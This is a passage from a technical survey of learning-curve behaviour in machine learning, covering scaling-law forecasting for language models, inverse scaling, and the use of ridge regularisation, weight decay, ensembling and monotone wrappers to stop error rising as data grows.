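The constant e is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the costs of a finite model and of finite data. Training takes about 6ND operations, and if a developer always splits the compute between N and D in the best way, the formula becomes a power law with offset in C. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, fitted one to six language models with 34 million to 344 million weights, using 20 training tokens per weight:

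L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700·C^(−0.317)

Every tenfold increase in compute roughly halves the part of the loss above 2.365.

### Why the curves look smooth

A scaling law for compute describes a best case at every point, because the developer picks a new model size, a new amount of data and new training settings for each budget. Ideally, the loss at budget C is

L*(C) = the lowest L(N, D) over all N and D with 6ND ≤ C.

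A larger budget allows every choice that a smaller one allows, so L* can never rise as the budget grows, even if every individual model's learning curve has a peak. In the least-squares example with 100 features, if some examples could be left unused, the error would stay at its low point from near n = 50 until about n = 134 and then fall, instead of peaking. Developers only approximate L*, since they can't try every combination. Language models also typically train on their text only about once, which keeps them away from the interpolation threshold.

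A smooth scaling law is weak evidence about what happens when one fixed model gets more data. Choosing model size and dataset size to minimise pretraining loss also does not guarantee that performance on a particular task improves with every increase in compute.

### Pretraining loss and task performance

Pretraining loss is the average negative log of the probability that the model gives to the next token of held-out text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.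 Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, capability scores still rise about half as fast as the open-weight frontier, which is progress that even a perfect forecast of the loss would miss.

Trends in loss over calendar time are less dependable than scaling laws, because methods and budgets change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses OpenAI published for its models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so a line fitted to the earlier models would have badly underestimated how much the later ones improved. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. If so, the acceleration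 need not mean that the relationship between loss and compute changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the acceleration is a measurement artefact but notes that the held-out dataset was small.

Forecasting a particular task requires another formula, from loss to task performance. A common choice is y = a·exp(c·x) + b, where x is the loss on held-out text and y is the task score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and co-authors and sorted them into six categories:

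| Category | Task performance as pretraining loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | improves along a straight line once the loss is suitably transformed |
| Inverse | gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | changes direction |
| Noisy | improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | shows no clear relationship |
| Breakthrough | stays flat, then improves quickly |

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. Performance did not necessarily get worse on the other 28. A breakthrough task can improve throughout and still be hard to forecast, much like a learning curve with a phase transition. A trendless task may show a trend when tested on a wider range of models. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Lourie and colleagues found no trend in models from a second project, which covered only a narrow range of losses. Gadre's models covered a wider range and did show a trend.

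The category can also depend on how researchers run the test. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, was nonmonotonic in Gadre's data but followed a clean trend in the second project, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The choice of held-out text matters too. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on general web text, models trained on two different text collections followed the same trend on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. When they measured loss on code, one collection seemed much better. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, switching from web text to code reversed which collection looked better. The 39% therefore applies to one study's tasks and set-up, but it is low enough that a developer should check each task before trusting a forecast.

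### Tasks that got worse with scale

Inverse scaling means that task performance gets worse as the loss on the training objective falls. It resembles the mismatch between losses that causes dipping. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find examples and gave prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. They tested models trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations.

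"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" proposes four causes for larger models doing worse on some tasks. Larger models may repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions in the prompt. For example, when told to repeat a sentence containing a spelling mistake, larger models corrected the mistake more often than small ones did. Models may also imitate faulty reasoning in their training text, solve an easier task that resembles the real one, or draw the wrong lesson from correct examples in the prompt.

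Some of these trends soon reversed. When researchers included Google's larger PaLM models, performance on several of the winning tasks fell with scale and then rose again. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on four tasks still fell with scale under the default test, although worked examples or step-by-step reasoning could change those trends. On many of the U-shaped tasks, the largest model did about as well as the smallest or worse. On one task, performance rose at first and then fell.

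These results come from models released by early 2023, most of them only pretrained, so they are a poor guide to what current models get wrong. They are still evidence that the direction of a trend among small models may not hold for larger ones.

### Formulas that can bend

Like the formulas for small-scale learning curves, the usual scaling laws cannot represent a reversal. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, prove this for four of them and propose a replacement that joins several power laws smoothly:

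y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is the loss or another performance measure, and x is the quantity that grows, such as the training set size. The product has one factor for each break, a place where the slope changes on a plot with two logarithmic axes. The constants have these roles:

- a is the level that y approaches with unlimited x.
- b sets the height of the curve.
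- c₀ is the steepness of the first stretch, where y − a falls in proportion to x^(−c₀).
- dᵢ is the position of break i.
- cᵢ is the change in steepness there. After the first break, y − a is proportional to x^(−c₀−c₁), so the curve rises if c₀ + c₁ is negative.
- fᵢ sets how gradual the break is, with small values giving a sharp bend.

Fitting a curve that falls, rises and falls again takes two breaks and therefore nine constants. With enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for it, and only its forecasts can test it. Caballero and colleagues fitted it to results at smaller scales and used it to predict results at larger ones. It gave the best forecast on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the next best formula. On one bird-recognition task, its typical error was about 2%, compared with about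 9% for a power law with an offset. However, most of the test curves cover only the region around a single break, so these results are weak evidence of how well the formula forecasts across several breaks.

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the formula to several inputs at once, such as model size, dataset size and training steps. The building block is

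K = b · ∏ᵢ xᵢ^(−cᵢ₀) · ∏ⱼ [1 + (∏ᵢ xᵢ^(cᵢⱼ)/dⱼ)^|1/fⱼ|]^(−fⱼ)

The constants do much the same jobs as before, but a break now lies where a product of powers of the inputs equals dⱼ. Its position in dataset size can therefore move with model size. The complete formula combines such blocks:

y = a₀ + 1/[1/(G + O) + 1/a₂], with O = 1/(B + 1/a₁)

G is the loss from what the network has not yet learned. It includes a separate term for each input that can limit performance, as Hoffmann's formula does for model size and data. O is the harm from overfitting, which grows as B shrinks and cannot exceed a₁. The constant a₀ is the lowest achievable loss, and a₂ caps measures that have a maximum, such as the error rate. G and B also contain terms for settings that do harm when too large, such as the learning rate. The curve can reverse direction because the formula adds a falling term to a rising one.

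This formula gave the best forecasts on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. The alternatives included three simplified versions of it that can represent the same curves, so Caballero and colleagues attribute its better forecasts to its structure rather than to extra flexibility. The simplest alternative, Hoffmann's formula, did not give the best forecasts on any task.

### Predicting a bend before it happens

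Even a flexible formula can predict a bend from points that all lie before it only if those points carry some trace of it. In the one-input formula, the first break multiplies y − a by [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−cf). With c = −1, which makes the curve less steep or turns it upwards, the factor raises y − a by these amounts:

| Position x, relative to the break at d | Gradual break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.2) |
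|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.0002% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 15% |
| 2 | 200% | 101% |

Even halfway to a sharp break, measurement noise of 1% would hide its effect on the curve. A gradual break is easier to detect but still hard to forecast. When f = 1 and x is far below d, the factor is about 1 − cx/d, which depends only on the ratio c/d, so a small change of slope nearby looks the same as a large one far away.

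Caballero and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after training networks to compute the parity of 4 bits out of 40, a task on which the loss barely changes for the first few hundred steps. Their unified formula forecast the later improvement accurately, but each data point was an average over more than 100 training runs. They then simulated the curve without noise and found that the fit still needed points close enough to each break.

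Varying several inputs partly solves this problem, because a break that is too far out to measure for a large model may be easy to measure for a small one. The least-squares peak moves in proportion to the number of features, so measuring it with 10, 20 and 40 features would show where to expect it with 1,000. This works only if the break has the same cause at every size.

### Learning to forecast from other training runs

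Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replace the formula with a neural network called NeuNeu. They trained it on 144 pretraining runs of public language models, covering six model sizes and 24 text collections, with accuracy on 66 tasks recorded during each run. To forecast a new run, NeuNeu uses the accuracies so far and the probability that the model currently gives to each of 256,000 held-out tokens. The average loss would hide much of this detail, since two models can have the same average but predict different tokens poorly.

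From the first 20% of a run, NeuNeu predicted later accuracies with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a logistic formula that converts loss into accuracy. It also did better than a broken scaling law on almost all of the main benchmarks. Hu and colleagues gave both formulas an advantage by supplying the true future loss. NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two runs would end with higher accuracy 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the logistic formula.

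About 90% of the improvement over the logistic formula came from using a neural network that takes past accuracies as input, and the rest came from the token probabilities. The error did not grow when Hu and colleagues left 13 tasks out of the training data. They conclude that existing scaling laws fail because their formulas are too restrictive, rather than because the problem is impossible. That seems right for bends that resemble ones in earlier runs, but it does not follow for a new kind of bend, because NeuNeu would not have been trained on any examples of it.

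The task is also easier than forecasting a large model from small ones, since NeuNeu is given the start of the run it has to predict. NeuNeu's predicted ranges are fairly reliable, as those meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 77.6%. Most scaling-law methods give a single curve with no range. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) also tries to fix this, and its tests include double-descent curves.

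### Repeated training data

Hoffmann's formula treats every training token as new. As high-quality text runs short, developers repeat some of it, and even carefully filtered collections contain duplicates. Muennighoff and co-authors found in 2023 that repeating a whole collection up to about four times costs almost nothing. Their formula replaces D with an effective amount of data,

D′ = U·[1 + r(1 − exp(−R/r))],

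where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes and r is a fitted constant. D′ grows with every pass but never exceeds U(1 + r), so the predicted loss levels off and cannot rise. The unified formula, which has an overfitting term, forecast losses from the same group's experiments with an error of about 0.8%, compared with 6% for Muennighoff's formula.

The loss can rise when only part of the data repeats. Hernandez and co-authors reported this in 2022, and Chudnovsky and colleagues measured it again with training budgets closer to current practice. In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and the other 10% came from a pool of documents that each appeared R times. Compute and total tokens stayed fixed, so a higher R meant a smaller pool.

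The loss was highest at an intermediate R, typically about 3% above a run without repetition. For the model with 344 million weights, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. Smaller pools repeated more often and larger pools repeated less often both raised the loss less. So over part of the range, replacing repeats with distinct documents made the model worse.

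Making up for a 3% rise takes a lot of compute because the scaling law is so flat at this point. The worst run with the largest model only matched a run without repetition that used two thirds of the compute. For the smallest model, the matching run used 81% of the compute. These compute estimates depend on a scaling law fitted to only six runs, so they are less certain than the peak itself.

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in linear regression without label noise. The learner is given only some of the relevant features, and the missing ones act as noise, as in the least-squares peak. This noise tends to average out across different examples, but copying an example repeats its noise and gives it more weight. The extra weight is small if there are few copies. If a tiny pool is copied many times, the learner can fit it almost exactly without doing much worse on the rest. The damage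 is greatest when the pool has a lot of weight but is too large to memorise in this way.

As the models grew, the worst number of repeats fell roughly as 2.31 × 10¹⁰·N^(−0.96), where N is the number of weights. This scaling law cannot hold indefinitely, because at around 60 billion weights it would put the worst case at R = 1, which means no repetition. Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested no models above 344 million weights.

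## Regularisation as a remedy

An engineer who cannot forecast a peak may still be able to remove it by changing the learner. For least squares, the standard change is a ridge penalty. The learner then chooses the weights w that minimise

|Xw − y|² + λ|w|²,

and the solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix.

### What the penalty does to small eigenvalues

Let g be an eigenvalue of XᵀX, which is n times the matching eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix. Along its eigenvector, unpenalised least squares multiplies the noise variance by 1/g. Ridge regression multiplies it by g/(g + λ)², which goes to zero as g does and never exceeds 1/(4λ).

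The penalty introduces bias because it also multiplies the true weight in that direction by g/(g + λ). In the earlier case with one feature and one example, the noise moved the fitted weight by 50. With λ = 0.25, the noise moves it by only 0.02, but the fitted weight stays close to zero whatever the true weight is. Keeping a weight near zero is sensible when the data contain almost no information about it.

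For isotropic normal features, each of the d directions carries an average share |b|²/d of the signal. The excess risk is therefore the average over training sets of

Σ (λ²|b|²/d + s²g) / (g + λ)²,

where the sum includes the directions with g = 0. Setting the derivative of any one term to zero gives

λ = d·s²/|b|²,

whatever g is. A single penalty is therefore best for every direction at once, and it should be larger when the noise is strong or the signal weak.

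### The monotonicity theorem

In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran and colleagues proved that ridge regression has a monotone learning curve when the best λ is used at each n. They assume independent standard normal features, an output linear in those features, and normal noise of constant variance. The result holds for every n, d and set of true weights, whereas most earlier theory covered only the limit of large problems.

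With the best λ, each term of the sum simplifies to s²/(g + λ). One more example adds a row to X, and by Cauchy's interlacing theorem this cannot lower any of the ordered eigenvalues of XᵀX. So no term can rise, and neither can the average. This proof fails without a penalty because, below the threshold, a new example turns a zero eigenvalue, which contributes no noise, into a positive one that may be tiny.

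Nakkiran and colleagues show that any fixed λ larger than the best value also gives a monotone curve. The same argument works down to half the best value, since each term of the original sum still falls as g grows.

### The worked example with a penalty

In the example with d = 100, |b|² = 1 and s² = 0.25, the best penalty is λ = 25. The exact risk has no simple formula, but Dicker (2016), in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, derived its limit for large n and d. In the notation used here, the limit is

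E(n) ≈ ½[ q + √(q² + 4|b|²s²) ], with q = |b|²(1 − n/d) − s².

At n = 100, for example, q is −0.25 and the excess risk is ½(−0.25 + √1.0625) = 0.39. The excess risk is an increasing, convex function of q, and q falls linearly as n grows, so this curve is convex as well as monotone.

The table compares it with the unpenalised learner and with a penalty that is too weak. Both ridge columns use the large-sample limit.

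| n | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 25 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.755 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 75 | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 2.60 | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| 100 | infinite | 1.18 | 0.39 |
| 110 | 2.78 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The weak penalty makes the peak finite but leaves it in place. A weak penalty may also explain why the ridge classifier, whose strength was fixed at the default, still peaked on 14% of the benchmark datasets in LCDB 1.1.

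The best penalty also makes forecasts safer, though not accurate. A power law through the ridge values at n = 20 and n = 40 predicts 0.56 at n = 98, where the true value is 0.40. Without the penalty, the same method missed by a factor of 37. But at n = 2,000 the ridge power law predicts 0.25, about 19 times too high, because the ridge curve is well-behaved but does not follow a power law.

### Why λ needs retuning

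In this example λ = 25 is best at every n, but only because the penalty is added to the summed squared error. Many programs penalise the average squared error instead. A strength of μ on that scale corresponds to λ = nμ, so the best μ is 25/n, which falls as n grows. If someone tunes μ to 0.25 at n = 100 and keeps it there, the excess risk at n = 400 is 0.11, compared with 0.08 with no penalty. With μ fixed at 0.25, the excess risk can never fall below 0.04, because the penalty keeps shrinking every weight by a fifth.

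When some features vary more than others, the best λ changes with n even on the summed scale. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in their simulation with 30 features, where the learning curve had two peaks and retuning λ at each n removed both.

The best value also depends on the noise and the true weights, which are unknown in practice. When the noise variance is known, Dicker estimates |b|² as the average squared output minus that variance. The resulting risk is within order 1/√n of the ideal risk, provided that n/d stays away from 1, so the result does not cover the region of the peak. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026) instead uses an iterative method to estimate the penalty from the sample. In simulations with 100 examples, this method's error was close to the best possible over a wide range of d/n and lower than the error with a fixed penalty.

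### Beyond isotropic features

Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that tuned ridge regression is monotone for normal features with any covariance matrix. They could prove monotonicity only for a modified penalty, which requires rescaling the features to be isotropic. This rescaling requires knowing the covariance matrix, but unlabelled data may be enough to estimate it.

Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved the conjecture in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. Their proof doesn't require normal features or a linear relationship, but it assumes that the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same as the proportion changes. They show that a ridge fit to the whole training set is equivalent to the average of many fits to random subsets of it, each with a weaker penalty or none. It is easier to prove that a learner is monotone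 when it chooses the best subset size, and the equivalence extends that result to ridge. In the worked example at n = 100, averaging unpenalised fits to random subsets of about 61 examples would give the same excess risk of 0.39.

*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) extends the result to test data from a different distribution than the training data. The best penalty then generally depends on the test distribution, so tuning on data like the training set could miss it. The paper also proves that a badly tuned penalty can give a non-monotone curve.

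Constant noise is essential, as Nakkiran and colleagues show with a two-feature counterexample. With probability 0.98, an example has the first feature equal to 1, the second equal to 0 and an output of exactly 1. Otherwise the first feature is 0, the second is 1, and the output is +20 or −20 at random. The best predictor is linear, so the model is not misspecified. Yet with the best λ at each sample size, the expected loss rises from 8.157 with one example to 8.179 with two. A loss of 8 is unavoidable, so the excess loss rises by about 14%.

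The cause resembles the rare point that made plain least squares worse. Adding a second example nearly doubles the chance that the training set contains a noisy one. The noisy direction needs a strong penalty and the clean one needs almost none, but the same λ applies to both.

### Weight decay in neural networks

Weight decay, the neural network counterpart of the ridge penalty, shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. Nakkiran and colleagues tested it in 2020 on five-layer convolutional networks of varying width, trained on CIFAR-100 for a million steps. Test error peaked at an intermediate width with little or no weight decay, but was largely monotone when each width had its best amount. No single amount was best for all widths.

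Their evidence on sample size comes from a simpler model, with 500 fixed random ReLU features and a ridge penalty on the output weights. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the model's error fell steadily as the training set grew when the penalty was set to its best value, but peaked along the way when the penalty was too weak.

More recent work applies the idea to language models that make many passes over a small text collection. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens. With the customary weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes. They then tuned the weight decay too:

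| Weights | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

The loss now fell with every increase in model size, closely following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of weights in billions. The formula has three constants fitted to only four model sizes, so the predicted limit of 3.43 is less certain than the reversal of the trend.

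*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found that large weight decay helps, in models of up to 1.4 billion weights trained on up to 400 million distinct tokens. It required an extensive search for good settings at each combination of model and data size, and it names finding a way to transfer settings between sizes as the natural next step. Retuning at every anchor therefore adds a lot of computation to measuring a learning curve this way.

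### Early stopping

In linear regression, stopping gradient descent early has an effect similar to a ridge penalty. Gradient descent first fits the directions where the input covariance has large eigenvalues, so stopping early leaves the weights along the small-eigenvalue directions near zero. "Deep Double Descent" (2019) reports that more data never hurt in its experiments when training stopped at the best time, though in one case test error still peaked at an intermediate model size.

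The best time to stop training varies, just as the best λ does. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained language models repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. At a fixed model size, the validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose. Larger models reached their minimum in fewer passes.

Early stopping also conflicts with waiting for the second descent of an epoch-wise curve, because a rule that stops at the first sign of overfitting never gets past the peak. The survey *Regularisation in neural networks* (2026) lists this as an unresolved contradiction and calls for research into when epoch-wise double descent occurs. Stopping early is safer for diffusion models, where the second descent can end above the earlier minimum. Urfin and colleagues calculate that a ridge penalty also removes the peak and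 the high plateau after it in their random-features model.

### Ensembling

Averaging several models reduces variance, which causes the least-squares peak. But it reduces only the part of the error that differs between the models. For E models trained on the same data, Yang and colleagues write the expected loss as

shared error + (single-model error − shared error)/E.

The shared error includes the bias and any error the training set causes in every model. Minimum-norm least squares has no random starting point, so copies trained on the same data are identical and averaging them changes nothing. Patil and Du's ensembles work because each member is trained on a different subset of the data.

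Neural networks differ from run to run. Yang and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of several networks reduced the late rise in validation loss and delayed the best stopping point. For the same compute, an ensemble of four networks had a loss 0.16 per token lower than one network of twice the width. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each beat the estimated limit for a single regularised model of any size. The best settings for large ensembles used more passes over the data and less weight decay per model, presumably because averaging removes some of the overfitting.

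Averaging does not always remove the peak. *Double Descent, Ensemble Emergence, and Large Model Averaging in High-Dimensional Multimodel Prediction* (2026) analyses equally weighted averages of regression models with different numbers of features, and finds that the peak shrinks but remains. Similarly, in Cheng and Spiegel's convolutional networks, averaging 16 runs was not enough to remove the peak with random labels.

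Most of the neural network evidence concerns peaks in error as model size or training time increases, and it shows that regularisation can remove them. Peaks in learning curves share the same cause, so regularisation can probably remove those too, but few of these experiments varied only the training set size n.

### When regularisation makes a curve worse

Loog and colleagues added a small penalty to the one-weight least-squares problem with a common point (0.1, 1) and a rare point (1, 1), this time giving the rare point a probability of 0.01. The learning curve is monotone without the penalty, but a penalty of strength 0.01/n makes it non-monotone.

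The best slope for this problem is about 5.5. A single common example gives a slope of 10 without the penalty but 5 with it, which is close to the best value, so the expected loss starts at 0.41 instead of 0.81. As more common examples arrive, they outweigh the penalty and push the slope back towards 10. If the penalty applies to the average squared error, the expected loss rises to about 0.70 at n = 20, compared with 0.77 without the penalty. So the penalty makes the curve ill-behaved even though it improves the predictions at both sizes.

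The fair coin with a uniform prior got worse for the same reason, as its starting guess was already perfect. Ridge regression starts from a guess that all weights are zero. If that guess is correct in the worked example and λ stays at 25, the excess risk starts at zero and rises to about 0.15 near n = 125 before falling. The fixed penalty has therefore created a peak away from n = d. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the best λ for a signal of zero is infinite.

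A penalty can also make the error rise as the model grows. Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, analyses networks with a penalty based on the products of weights along each path from input to output. The error falls, rises and falls again as the width grows, and the shrinkage itself causes the rise. Within that theory, no penalty that does not depend on the width can remove the rise. Yu does not claim that this explains double descent in unregularised networks.

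### Causes that a penalty cannot reach

Regularisation reduces peaks because they come from variance, which shrinkage lowers. It does not fix dipping, which comes from a mismatch between losses that shrinkage leaves in place. In the four-point problem by Ben-David and co-authors, the learner's slope has the wrong sign. A ridge penalty makes the slope smaller but cannot change its sign, so the error stays at 0.95 for every λ. The remedy in that case is a different loss or a richer model class.

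In the phase transition with 99 noise features, a penalty hurts performance because it discourages the large weight that the one informative feature needs. With λ = 1, the error would still be about 0.4 at n = 1,000, long after the unpenalised learner's error has reached zero.

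## Wrappers that keep a learner from getting worse

A wrapper leaves the learner unchanged and chooses which of its predictors to use. It treats the training set size n as a setting to choose, like the strength of a penalty. When new data arrive, the wrapper trains a new predictor, compares it with the one in use, and switches only if the new one appears better. If the true risks were known, the wrapper's learning curve could never rise. The wrapper has to estimate them, so it needs some protection against switching to a worse predictor.

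### Three wrappers for classifiers

Viering, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, proposed three wrappers for data that arrive in batches, one batch per round:

- *MT-Simple* splits each batch into a training part and a validation part. It trains a new classifier on all the training data so far, then measures the error of the new and the retained classifier on the new validation part. It switches if the new one makes no more mistakes. Afterwards it adds the validation part to the training data for later rounds.
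- *MT-HT* does the same but switches only if a hypothesis test finds the new classifier significantly better at a chosen level α.
- *MT-CV* uses cross-validation. It assigns every example to one of K folds and trains K classifiers per round, each on all folds but one. It compares their average error on the left-out folds with that of the K classifiers from the best earlier round. It then returns the single classifier with the lowest error from whichever round won.

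MT-HT uses McNemar's exact test, which counts only the validation examples that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. If the classifiers are equally good, each of these examples is equally likely to favor either one. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, that the new classifier would get at least as many of these examples right as it did.

In any round, MT-HT switches to a worse classifier with probability at most α. Viering and colleagues conclude that a run of n rounds contains no rise in error with probability at least (1 − α)ⁿ. This guarantee is weak for long runs. With α = 0.05 and 150 rounds, the bound is only about 0.0005. To keep the chance of any rise to at most β, α has to be 1 − (1 − β)^(1/n), which is about 0.00034 for β = 0.05 and 150 rounds. (The paper's formula has β in place of 1 − β.)

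### What a test costs

Suppose one classifier is right and the other wrong on 10% of cases, and the new classifier's error is one percentage point lower. It then wins on 5.5% of cases and loses on 4.5%. With m validation examples, the measured difference in error has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about √(0.1/m). A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of 1.645 standard deviations. The mean difference reaches that size when

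m = 1.645² × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 2,700.

Even then, the test has only an even chance of detecting the gain, because the measured difference falls below its mean half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 6,200 examples. At the stricter level of 0.00034, the test needs about 11,500 examples for an even chance.

The test needs more examples as the learning curve flattens. If two later classifiers disagree on 1% of cases and their error rates differ by 0.1 percentage points, a test at the 5% level needs about 27,000 examples to have an even chance of detecting the difference. A learner can therefore keep improving for a long time without any single step large enough to pass the test.

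With very small validation sets, the p-value can never be low enough to allow a switch. If the new classifier is right in all k disagreements, the p-value is 2⁻ᵏ, so a switch at the 5% level requires at least five disagreements. Two classifiers that disagree on 10% of cases will disagree, on average, on four of 40 validation examples. Viering and colleagues saw MT-HT get stuck on an old classifier when the validation sets were small and α was strict. A learner that stays stuck is not consistent, but they point out that increasing the size of the validation set each round solves this problem.

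### The experiments and the slower learning

Viering and colleagues wrapped an unpenalised least-squares classifier and tried it on three problems: an artificial one with 500 features that causes a peak, an artificial one that causes dipping, and MNIST digits described by 500 random Fourier features. They also ran the classifier with a ridge penalty tuned on the validation data. Each cell gives the error averaged over the whole run, followed by the share of rounds in which the error rose, averaged over 100 runs:

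| Method | Peaking | Dipping | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 0.198; 31% | 0.49; 50% | 0.42; 27% |
| MT-Simple | 0.195; 23% | 0.45; 37% | 0.40; 12% |
| MT-HT | 0.208; 0% | 0.38; 0% | 0.41; 0% |
| MT-CV | 0.208; 34% | 0.28; 19% | 0.41; 28% |
| Tuned ridge penalty | 0.147; 43% | 0.49; 50% | 0.35; 45% |

MT-HT almost never let the error rise (the zeros are rounded). But on the peaking problem its average error was slightly higher than with no wrapper, probably because it kept old classifiers long after better ones were available. The tuned penalty did much better there and on MNIST. It did not help on the dipping problem, where all three wrappers helped because they compare classifiers by error rate rather than by the loss the learner minimises.

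Viering and Loog later asked whether monotonicity always has to slow learning. These experiments don't settle that question, but they suggest trying a tuned penalty first if the curve peaks and a wrapper first if it dips.

### Monotone with high probability and monotone in expectation

On the peaking problem, the tuned penalty had the most rises within single runs, but its average curve had no visible rise. A wrapper can be designed for one of two kinds of monotonicity. It is monotone with high probability if, in most runs, the risk of the predictor in use never goes up. It is monotone in expectation, the definition used so far, if the learning curve C(n) never goes up. Monotonicity with high probability may matter more to someone who collects data only once.

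Neither property guarantees the other. Suppose one more example lowers the error by 0.0004 in 99.9% of runs and raises it by 0.5 in the rest. The expected error then rises by about 0.0001, although almost every run improves. This may be why the average curves of MT-HT did not look entirely monotone on the two artificial problems. If no individual curve rose, the average could not rise either, so the rises must have come from the few bad switches.

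### A wrapper without validation data

Mhammedi (2020), in *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning*, avoids setting data aside. The wrapper goes through k = 1, 2, …, n. At each k it trains the base learner on the first k examples and compares the new predictor with the retained one on those same examples. It switches only if the new predictor's average training loss is lower by at least a gap, which up to constants is

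√(V·κ/k) + κ/k.

Here V is the variance of the difference between the two predictors' losses, and κ combines the complexity of the predictors with the required confidence. The gap in training loss is wide enough that, with high probability, overfitting alone cannot produce it, so a predictor that passes is also better on new data.

This requires a loss between 0 and 1 and a limit on complexity. In the main version, the learner outputs a probability distribution over predictors, and this distribution must not be too far from a prior fixed in advance. A second version limits the number of predictors that behave noticeably differently on a sample. The examples need not be independent, as long as each predictor's expected loss on the next example is the same regardless of the earlier examples.

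Mhammedi proves that the wrapper is monotone with high probability once n passes a modest threshold. Its excess risk is at most three times that of the base learner, plus a term that shrinks at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, ignoring slowly growing factors. In this sense, Mhammedi says, monotonicity need not worsen the rate of learning. But if the base learner's excess risk falls as 1/√n, tripling it means that the wrapper can need nine times as many examples to reach the same performance. The factor of three can be brought close to one, but only by enlarging the additional term.

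The gap can also be very wide. With the paper's constants, a class of only 1,000 classifiers, 95% confidence, and two classifiers that disagree on 10% of cases, a gain of one percentage point in training error justifies a switch only after more than 100,000 examples. This gives a guarantee for all sample sizes at once, but it requires far more than the 2,700 or 11,500 validation examples above. Near the interpolation threshold, the learner fits its training data almost exactly however bad its risk is, so the gap has to be especially wide there. The wrapper would probably keep an old predictor until n was well past the peak. Mhammedi ran no experiments, and notes that the wrapper may have to retrain the learner n times.

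The paper originally stated that a version of the wrapper was also monotone in expectation. Olivier Bousquet and collaborators found a mistake in the proof, and the corrected theorem allows the expected risk to rise by up to 1/nᵇ at each step, for a chosen b of at least 1. With b = 2, all the rises allowed after n = 1,000 add up to at most 0.001, so the correction matters more for theory than for practice.

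### Choosing how much of the data to use

The wrapper by Patil, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating multiple descents*, needs no stream of data and no memory of old predictors. It asks whether the learner would do better with fewer of the examples it already has. Their "zero-step" procedure works as follows:

1. Set aside a small validation set.
2. Choose a grid of sample sizes up to the number of remaining examples.
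3. For each size, draw one or more random subsets, train the learner on each, and average the predictions.
4. Return the averaged predictor with the lowest validation loss.

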